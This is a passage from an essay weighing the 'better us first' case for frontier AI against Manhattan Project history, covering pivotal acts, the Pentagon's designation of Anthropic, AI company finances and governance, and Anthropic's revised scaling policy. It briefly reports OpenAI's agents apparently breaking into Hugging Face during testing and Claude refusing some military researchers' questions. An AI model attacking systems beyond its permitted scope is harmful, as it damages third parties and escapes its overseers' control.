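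The attack was a much less clear demonstration than Trinity. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't conclude until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out. Outsiders needed weeks of investigation to learn what had happened. Even then, they could draw quite different lessons from it, whereas Hiroshima clearly showed the danger of the weapon itself. An engineer might conclude that the test environment needed better containment, while Gibbons concludes that surety is much harder for AI than for nuclear weapons.

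The attack did have effects. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, and in September the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, though they may have had other reasons. But OpenAI began releasing Astra less than eight weeks after the attack. A builder can't rely much on such warnings, since it doesn't choose how bad they are. This warning also came from one of the companies that had promised to be careful, so a supporter of "better us first" can't easily count it as a benefit of having OpenAI at the frontier.

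### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, has the most drastic proposal. He argues that if one careless project can kill everyone, a careful project achieves nothing by merely finishing first, because the careless one will finish later. He says the first builder must therefore use its AI for a "pivotal act" that stops anyone else from building an unaligned superintelligence. His usual example is using the AI to destroy all the world's graphics processors, the chips on which companies train AI. He uses this example to show how much power such an act would take, and doesn't recommend it as a plan.

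His reasoning is hard to fault if one accepts the premise about the careless project. But as Yudkowsky himself stresses, an AI that can disable the world's chips against the wishes of every army could do almost anything else. The builder would have to trust the AI's alignment completely when there had been the least time to test it. He doubts that any act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work.

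Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected in 2022 that even planning a pivotal act is dangerous. A company that intends to take control of everyone else's computers gives others a reason to stop it or to get there first. Its own staff might also have trouble trusting one another. He would rather see many institutions bring about the same result together, for example by regulating the hardware. Critch's objection resembles the one Sutskever and Brockman made to Musk in 2017. No frontier AI company says it plans a pivotal act.

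The first builder might do something gentler, such as using its AI to solve alignment and publishing the solution, or using it to invent better ways of checking whether a country is keeping to a treaty. These acts work only if rivals adopt the solution or sign the treaty, so they don't stop the careless project that made the pivotal act seem necessary. They might still be the best use of a lead that anyone has suggested.

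### "Then what?"

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks people who want America to beat China to AGI what they would do if they won and had a year before China caught up. They could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale. They could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. They could share the technology to placate China, or do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth.

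Gwern argues that most people who favour a race haven't chosen from this list, and that governments usually prefer something easier than anything on it. He compares these drastic options to John von Neumann's wish to bomb the Soviet Union before it had atomic weapons, which might have preserved America's monopoly but which the United States was never going to do. He also doesn't accept that AGI itself will think of something, because if the only plans that would work are ones the government refuses to carry out, a smarter adviser will just recommend one of them again.

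Gwern's question is fair, but it damages some versions of the argument less than others. Someone who wants AGI only to deter a Chinese attack could answer that the plan is to have a counter-threat ready when China gets AGI too. That answer would have satisfied Frisch and Peierls. But it doesn't help with alignment, and anyone who gives it concedes that the race will continue.

Amodei's answer is a coalition of democracies. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the coalition using military superiority as a stick and a share in AI's benefits as a carrot, isolating its opponents until they were better off joining. Amodei compared the offer to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American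 heavy water.

Unlike the MAUD Committee and Compton, Amodei's plan says what the lead is for, but it doesn't say what the coalition would do if China refused its offer. Baruch also had a stick and a carrot, and the American monopoly on the bomb still had years left, but the Soviet Union preferred to build its own. If the coalition's offer failed, it would be back at Gwern's list, with less of its year left. Amodei would presumably reply that AI will make the stick and the carrot much bigger than Baruch's. That may be true if recursive self-improvement gives the coalition a decisive advantage, but then everyone has to hope that the coalition uses it well.

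### The Pentagon and Anthropic

An AI company also has to consider whether its government would let it decide. Anthropic learned part of the answer in 2026. It had signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) in July 2025, but the two later disagreed over the terms for using Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

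The negotiations failed, and on 3 March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which let it bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. Anthropic sued in two courts.

Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when a federal court in California threw out one of the designations. The court found that the department had misapplied the law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

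Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, will interfere with a system. The majority saw no need to find that Anthropic meant harm. They also thought the order followed from the company's refusal to accept a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this law, too, requires malicious intent.

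The department's strongest point was about reliability. It feared that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a mission. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said one possible operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after delivery. The court still thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

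By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that, in the meantime, the California court's injunction blocks one designation and the other remains in force. Contractors must remove Claude from military work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

Both sides have a reasonable principle. The department can say that in a democracy an elected government decides how the armed forces fight, and that letting a supplier veto operations gives that power to people nobody elected. Gibbons's complaint about AI executives supports the department, although she presents Anthropic's stand as an attempt to reduce harm. Anthropic can say that a company may refuse to sell a product for uses it considers dangerous, and that the department was free to buy from someone else without blacklisting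 Anthropic. "All lawful purposes" is also a weak limit where legislators haven't yet written laws for what AI makes possible, and Congress could settle much of the dispute by writing them.

Anthropic had more influence than the physicists of 1945, because training affects which tasks a model will carry out, while a bomb works regardless of its makers' opinions. The appeals court treated this influence as the security risk. A careful builder can therefore be legally excluded for having its main means of controlling how its technology is used, and the department can then turn to a company that asks for fewer assurances. A company that says it should be first because it would use the lead well should explain what it would do if its government wanted to use the lead differently.

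## How does the money shape the builder?

The fifth premise is that incentives would keep the builder careful, and many of those incentives come from the people who pay. The Manhattan Project had one payer, the US government, which wanted a weapon and didn't need to sell it. An AI company has investors, suppliers and customers, who don't all want the same thing. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had other customers, but it couldn't refuse all of its customers and still pay for its next model.

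### Two billion dollars and a fee of one dollar

The bomb cost roughly $2 billion, or about $36 billion in today's money according to La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan*. The government owned the factories and what they made, but private companies built and ran most of them under contract.

In late 1942 General Groves asked the chemical company DuPont to build the plutonium works. DuPont had made a fortune from explosives in the First World War, and in the 1930s critics had called such firms "merchants of death". Its directors didn't want to earn that name again, so they asked only for costs and a fee of one dollar, and gave up any claim to patents. Other contractors took ordinary fees, but DuPont's shareholders had almost nothing to gain from the bomb, and the company left the project in 1946.

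The officials who had spent the money did have something to lose, because most of Congress didn't know what it was paying for. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the government's war mobilisation office, warned Roosevelt that the cost was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of a weapon, and that if the project failed, it would face relentless investigation.

Leo Szilard heard a similar concern on 28 May 1945, when he and two colleagues visited Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state, at home in South Carolina. Szilard wanted to discuss the danger of an arms race with the Soviet Union. As he later recalled, Byrnes replied that the country had spent two billion dollars and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Byrnes asked how anyone could persuade Congress to pay for atomic research after the war if the project had no results to show. He also thought having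 the bomb would make the Soviet Union more manageable in Eastern Europe.

Szilard told this story years afterwards and had disliked the meeting, but the March memorandum shows that Byrnes did think this way. Neither source proves that money decided how the United States used the bomb, since officials were also trying to end the war. A public demonstration in a desert would also have shown Congress a result, so the spending was a strong reason to reveal the bomb but a weaker one to drop it on a city. It was also a reason not to abandon the project quietly, whatever anyone learned about Germany.

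### How a company pays for the next model

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to follow of any frontier company's, because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a total of $141.1 billion raised from investors up to June 2026, most of which the company still had. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), and sold more privately to seven technology companies. Anthropic (2026) puts the combined proceeds at about $119.5 billion before fees, including about $2 billion that went to existing shareholders.

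Investors can usually ask for votes or board seats. Even investors without either have some influence, because the company will probably need their money again. In a 2025 memo to staff about taking money from Gulf states, Amodei wrote that an implicit promise to invest in future rounds can give investors "some soft power", and that the company should hold firm if they asked for anything improper.

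The company then orders computing capacity, often years before it knows how much it will sell. By the end of September 2026 Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is about 25 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Anthropic owes Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage", in the prospectus's words. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* also lists up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running.

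Once the company has trained a model, it sells access to it. If sales grow, it can raise more money and order more computing capacity for the next model, but it still owes suppliers for the capacity it has already ordered even if they don't.

| Who pays | What they provide | What they can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders | Cash | One vote per share, though the founders can outvote them; they can also sell |
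| Suppliers that invest | Cash, chips, computing and credit | Payment for capacity used or unused; conditions on further credit; no general vote |
| Customers | Revenue | A model about as good as a competitor's, or they leave |

Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, that Broadcom supplies equipment to Anthropic, offers to lend it money for the rent, and has bought about $1 billion of its shares. Google is a supplier, a shareholder with 13.4 per cent and a direct competitor. Zinner points out that the existence of suppliers' contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic. Critics have claimed that Amazon's interests influenced Anthropic's lobbying on a California safety bill in 2024, but outsiders can't easily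 check this.

"Better us first" assumes that a builder gains ground on its rivals, but in this market it may also finance them. Anthropic pays several billion dollars a month to SpaceXAI, which also trains frontier models and may be one of the less careful developers that Anthropic says it doesn't want to leave in front.

In the short run, being rich makes a company freer to be careful, and Anthropic doesn't have to rush to pay its bills. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September. Its cash in June and the proceeds of the share sale come to roughly $250 billion, enough to pay those bills three times over. The contracts also don't oblige it to train anything, because it can use the same chips to serve existing customers or do safety research.

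Anthropic needs to grow because more than $800 billion falls due later. Financial Express reports that, according to the prospectus, the company's success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable models. Askell and colleagues' "calculated bet" requires less than that, only a place at the frontier. thezvi goes further than Financial Express, reading the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If that reading is right, Anthropic's business plan depends on the process that would leave the company the least time to check its systems.

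### The latest figures

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion, from its filing | About $10 billion, from unnamed sources |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion on an adjusted basis, from unnamed sources |
| Annualised revenue | About $68 billion, if one multiplies the quarter by four | About $50 billion at the end of November, unconfirmed |
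| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion at the closing share price on 20 November | $1.25 trillion in a private funding round, from unnamed sources |

Quarterly figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited, but a company can be sued if they are false. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of this to changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes gained value as the company did, so this part of the loss is a sign of success.

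The figures for OpenAI are much less certain. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* relays the quarterly results and the valuation from CNBC's sources. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue of about $50 billion had not grown in two months and that quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below the company's own projections. Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September. Quarterly revenue of $10 billion fits the lower figure better.

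Investors have become choosier about OpenAI. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that OpenAI had first hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and that it had put off its IPO. According to CNBC's sources, it raised $15 billion, which would cover about four months of losses at the third quarter's rate. OpenAI also raised $122 billion in March, so it isn't about to run out of money. But it will need investors' goodwill again sooner than Anthropic will, which makes it harder for OpenAI to disappoint them.

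### DeepMind's bargain with Google

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, DeepMind's founders tried to protect their aims through the terms of the sale. They asked for the ethics board mentioned earlier and a ban on military uses of their technology. The sale gave them the use of Google's computers, and they no longer had to spend their time raising money.

The ethics board apparently met only once, in 2015. For several years DeepMind's founders negotiated for more independence. They wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, arguing that a single company shouldn't control AGI. Google, which was covering DeepMind's losses (about £477 million in 2019), ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing. In 2023, after ChatGPT's success, it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. In 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons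 or surveillance.

DeepMind's founders had most of their bargaining power before the sale. Afterwards they could resign, but they couldn't take the company with them. Still, having a rich owner had one advantage for safety, because Google's advertising business covered DeepMind's costs and DeepMind didn't need to sell chatbots. Google was patient only as long as nobody threatened its main business.

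### OpenAI's nonprofit and its investors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which its founders said would leave it free of financial obligations. OpenAI says they realised by early 2017 that AGI would cost billions of dollars. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that funding was the biggest thing outside their direct control. He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough for AGI, while OpenAI's reported operating loss for one quarter of 2026 was more than $10 billion.

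In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company inside the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control and owed its duty to the mission. On paper this answered the fifth premise well, because investors could fund the company without controlling it.

The board used its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on the decision, but it offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The employees had other reasons for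 backing him, including the board's failure to explain its decision. Even so, the board's legal control gave it little power once Microsoft had offered to hire all the staff.

Investors later asked for changes to OpenAI's structure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, led a $40 billion funding round in 2025 on terms that let it halve the total if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had already proposed to free the business from the nonprofit's control. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there.

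OpenAI completed the recapitalisation that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and removed the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general secured safety commitments, including that a committee of the nonprofit can stop a release. Investors got most of what they wanted, and the nonprofit seems to have kept its formal control largely because public officials could object.

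Musk asked a court to undo the whole change, and his case against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Ruwitch (2026) reports for NPR that he sought up to $150 billion for the foundation from OpenAI and Microsoft, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and an end to the for-profit company. On 18 May an advisory jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict.

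OpenAI won because Musk sued too late, so the verdict doesn't establish that it kept its promises to its founders and donors. Musk had given $38 million, owned a competing company and was the richest man in the world. If he couldn't get a ruling on that question, a smaller donor probably has little chance.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the beginning. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, this form lets directors put the public interest ahead of profit in some decisions but doesn't make them directly accountable to the public. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, and shareholders are the most likely to gain from that neglect.

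Anthropic responded with a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and can choose some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan for the trust to choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can now generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

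The trust's majority on the board is weaker than it sounds, because the trust fills only three of the seven seats alone. Shareholders elect another three, and a single special share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1 per cent of that vote. The trust nominates the seventh director, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that this person also needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

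NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds nothing in the prospectus that gives the trust direct power to dismiss Amodei. The trust would have to act through the directors it elects. What happened at OpenAI also raises the question of whether staff would stay if the trust succeeded.

The arrangement does protect Anthropic from investors. Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent, but their shares carry no general vote. The prospectus also warns shareholders that the company might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, which makes it harder for them to complain if it does. But this protection keeps power with the founders. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders will have no say and must trust seven people to always do the right thing. Sutskever and Brockman raised much the same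 objection to Musk's control of OpenAI.

The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, so there is less reason to suspect them of ordinary greed. They still have a reason to care about the share price, because a higher price means more to give away. Employees have the usual reasons to care, and they now see the price every day. The shares reached $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.91 on the second.

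When the shares went on sale, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote. But thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic's new structure hasn't yet faced a dispute on the scale of OpenAI's in 2023.

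### Does the money set AI apart from the bomb?

The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that political economy separates the AI race from the Manhattan Project. He sees trillionaires, junk bonds and financial engineering in the AI race, in place of "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls". He also passes on a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project wouldn't have caused a stock market crash.

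I think his remark about the crash is his best point. If the United States had cancelled the bomb in 1944, some contractors would have lost work and some officials would have faced awkward questions. If the leading AI companies stopped now, pension funds, chip makers and lenders would lose money, so they would have good reason to lobby against stopping. He is even right about the junk bonds, since Anthropic's debt is rated one notch below investment grade. But the argument holds even if the founders aren't greedy, because someone who cares only about safety and has signed contracts worth $895 billion still has to find the money.

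In a column that Mint carried, Peggy Noonan argues that the US government started and oversaw the atomic project, whereas private companies started and paid for AI without oversight from anyone who represented the public. She adds that the bomb's builders were trying to end a war, and that AI's leaders have no such excuse for hurrying. When an interviewer asked Altman whether he would press a button that paused every company at once, he said that "things like antitrust exemptions" would have to come first. Noonan considers this a lawyer's evasion, but it is also a real difficulty, because competitors who agree to hold back products can break competition law. Only a government can grant the exemption, though, which rather supports her main point.

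The companies usually reply, as *Claude's Constitution* does, that they need revenue to fund frontier research and to have influence. This explains why a careful company needs a lot of money, but it doesn't establish how much is enough, and the same argument would justify each new funding round. One can look instead at what a company has given up. Anthropic risked a $200 million contract, about what it earned every day that summer, when it refused the Pentagon's terms. The government's retaliation threatened much more of its business, but Anthropic still didn't give way. It also kept Claude Mythos Preview off the open market for a while. These are real costs, though small for a company of its size.

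Customers may also punish unsafe products. A bank won't keep a model that leaks its records, so a company that sells to banks has a commercial reason to prevent leaks. Customers will notice harm to themselves and can take their business elsewhere, but this pressure is much weaker when somebody else is harmed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI's revenue reportedly rose by about half that quarter. Growth then stalled in the autumn, but nothing in the reports connects this with the attack. A customer has even less reason to pay extra for a lower chance of a catastrophe that would affect everyone equally.

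State ownership would remove the need for customers, but the wartime state wasn't especially restrained. It bombed two cities, kept Szilard's petition from the president and went on building bombs after the war. Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, and most members of Congress learned what they had paid for only after Hiroshima, although Noonan says the government understood exactly what it was doing. A government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AGI would have to explain the spending to its legislature too. Its officials might well ask, as Byrnes asked Szilard, how they could get more money without showing results for what they had already spent.

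## Would the builder stop?

The sixth premise of the "better us first" argument is that the builder would stop if the case for building failed. A builder who takes the argument seriously may therefore have to give up a project that works, which is harder than what Byrnes worried about, having to explain a bomb that didn't work. The case for building can fail because the rival drops out, as Germany did, or because the technology turns out to be too dangerous for anyone to build. The war is an example of the first, but most of the promises AI companies have made are about the second.

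### Going ahead without Germany

On 27 March 1945, six weeks before Germany surrendered, the under secretary of war asked General Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves said he had heard no such rumours, and that backing out would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of all who had authorised, urged or even permitted the work. The two agreed that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not "the necessity for going ahead". *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes Groves's record of the conversation.

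Few documents provide such direct evidence on the sixth premise. Two officials considered what would happen if the rival disappeared, and decided that the work should continue. Japan was still fighting, and many people then and since have thought that was reason enough to continue. But Groves's point about reputations would have applied even if Japan had surrendered too.

Officials had hardly considered Germany as a target. According to Byers, the committee overseeing the project discussed in May 1943 where to use the first bomb, and generally favoured a concentration of Japanese ships because the Japanese seemed less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. The historian Andrew Rotter thinks Roosevelt meant the bomb for any enemy. He thinks Groves did too, since in late 1943 Groves began adapting a B-29, a bomber intended mainly for the Pacific, to carry it.

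Groves went further in 1954, at the hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance. He testified that from about two weeks after he took charge he had no illusion "but that Russia was our enemy", and that he ran the project on that basis. He took charge in September 1942, so he was dating this view to early October, nearly three months before Roosevelt approved the full programme. An American general in 1954 had good reason to say he had always distrusted the Russians, and in January 1944 Groves was still insisting that nobody could rule out a German bomb. He probably believed both that Russia was the enemy and that Germany might build a bomb. He also testified that Stimson had told him to produce the bomb as early as possible to end the war, and to save even a single day if he could. Neither Stimson's orders nor his own view of Russia gave him a reason to stop when Germany surrendered.

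### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had worked with Chadwick in Liverpool, joined the British mission at Los Alamos in early 1944. He wanted a bomb for the same reason as Frisch and Peierls, to make Hitler afraid to use one. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his later memoir, he recalls a dinner at the Chadwicks' house that March where Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally.

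Late in the year Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to go home. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file of claims that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had invented conversations in it, whose dates were easy to check. The chief admitted the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve and spent the rest of his research career on medical physics.

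Rotblat first published the story forty years later. He warned at the start of *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) that he had left out personal matters, which didn't mean they were unimportant. Historians have since filled in some of them. Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that Andrew Brown, who wrote biographies of both Chadwick and Rotblat, believes Rotblat was partly pushed out. Groves was furious that several French scientists on the British side of the project wanted to visit Joliot-Curie, by then a known Communist. It suited Chadwick to simplify matters by removing non-British members from his mission, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality. Brown also points out that Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would join Britain's own atomic programme.

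Other details are doubtful too. Rotblat said that a box with all his documents vanished from a train on his way home, but many of his Los Alamos papers are now in an archive in Cambridge. The historian Barton Bernstein questioned Rotblat's memory of Groves's remark. Wellerstein finds the remark plausible but a little "too perfect", and Groves's 1954 testimony makes it easier to believe.

The timing also suggests the dinner wasn't decisive. Robert Norris, who wrote a biography of Groves, comments under Wellerstein's article that the dinner was probably in the last week of March, so Rotblat stayed for about eight months afterwards. Another comment there quotes Rotblat saying that Chadwick told him about the German failure, and that Rotblat asked to leave a few days later. So at least one person on the project had a condition for stopping and acted on it when he heard it had been met.

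But even Rotblat was slow to act. He said in 1998 that soon after arriving he saw how enormous the American effort was and realised that Germany could hardly match it. He stayed because the Germans might find a shortcut. Norris adds that Groves tried to limit news of the German failure to keep the scientists working. Those who had joined because of Germany therefore depended on Groves for news of the German project.

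### Why the others stayed

Both before he left the project and long after, Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some were willing to put off the debate until after the war, because they believed the bomb would save American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat wrote that all of these scientists belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most of the scientists on the project were content to let others decide. He was not a neutral judge of people who had stayed, but Richard Feynman, who also stayed, gave a similarly unflattering explanation of his own choice. Byers reports that Feynman told the BBC near the end of his life that, in the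 rush to finish, he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

Robert Wilson, who led the cyclotron group at Los Alamos, tried to raise the question. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* records that in early 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with military intelligence. Wilson invited him anyway. About twenty people came to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

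Oppenheimer came and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and asked whether they should do so without knowing that atomic bombs were possible. The physicists also suspected that the army would keep the bomb secret after the war if nobody had demonstrated it. They concluded that they should finish and demonstrate the bomb so that the peace could take account of it. Wilson recalled this 37 years later and called the conclusion a "rationalization".

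It was still a serious argument, and arguably a better reason to continue than curiosity. If anyone could build a bomb, a peace settlement that ignored bombs might not last. But the argument had a deadline. The United Nations conference opened on 25 April, the delegates signed the Charter on 26 June, and the Trinity test took place on 16 July. By then this reason, like the German threat it had replaced, had largely lapsed, and the work continued. Oppenheimer could have replied that much of the peace was still unsettled in July, but a reason of this kind can be extended to fit almost any date. The argument also supported a demonstration of the bomb, which Oppenheimer and the rest of the Scientific Panel advised against ten days before the delegates signed the Charter.

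### Einstein's regret

Einstein is the best-known person to say that he would have acted differently. He said he would not have lifted a finger, a remark that Time traces to a 1947 *Newsweek* article. The Jerusalem Post's *This Week in History* quotes a stronger statement from 1954, when he told an old friend, the chemist Linus Pauling, that signing the letter to Roosevelt was the "one great mistake" of his life. Pauling recorded that Einstein also saw the danger of a German bomb as some justification for signing it.

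Einstein's regret is conditional in the way the sixth premise requires, since Germany was his reason for supporting the bomb and he withdrew his support once that reason had gone. But he wasn't working on the bomb, so he had nothing to stop. In the spring of 1945 he tried to help Szilard reach Roosevelt to discuss the bomb's effects on the postwar world. Byers writes that when Roosevelt died on 12 April, Einstein's letter was unopened on his desk. Einstein's signature had been enough to get $6,000 for experiments in 1939, but by 1945 the project had a target, a general in charge and a budget of two billion dollars.

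### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project came close to AGI "before we do", it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. This is the clearest promise by an AI company to give way to a rival. OpenAI left the details to individual agreements but suggested a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Nobody on the Manhattan Project wrote down anything as specific about Germany.

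The trigger makes the promise look more specific than it is. OpenAI decides whether the other project is careful enough, and there is no accepted method for estimating the chance of AGI. Someone at OpenAI who shared Amodei's view of how soon powerful AI could arrive, and who thought Anthropic was careful, would have to conclude that the suggested trigger had been met. But the words "before we do" may matter most, because OpenAI could reply that it was just as close itself. Few companies will admit that a rival is going to get there first when the lead changes every few weeks.

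OpenAI has apparently neither invoked the clause nor formally withdrawn it. It may have come closest to invoking it in November 2023, when the directors who had dismissed Altman approached Anthropic about a merger, as Reuters reported at the time. Anthropic declined. According to the New York Times, OpenAI executives told the board that its actions could destroy the company, and the director Helen Toner answered that this could be consistent with the company's mission. She was right about the Charter, under which OpenAI can fulfill its mission by helping another organization succeed.

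Altman's principles of 2026 ask only for occasional cooperation with other AGI projects, and nobody has to drop out of the race for that.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safety and security measures that each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if a model was about to reach a level before the measures were ready. The promise to pause depended on the danger, not on what competitors were doing.

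Anthropic replaced this in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework and said that more than two years of use had shown its benefits and shortcomings. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains Anthropic's main argument, which is that some of the old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. Otherwise Anthropic might fall behind, which it thought would be bad for safety. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

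GovAI stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any existing protection. But Anthropic did turn some future requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, including the requirement to reach level four on the five-level scale of protection against theft. AI companies were generally far from that level, so the old policy might soon have forced a long pause if Anthropic had kept it.

An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned in its text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The employee admitted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to the policy. In the post's discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic replied that people had this impression because Anthropic employees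 had said so on more than a dozen occasions, and had contrasted the policy with vaguer promises not to advance the frontier. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

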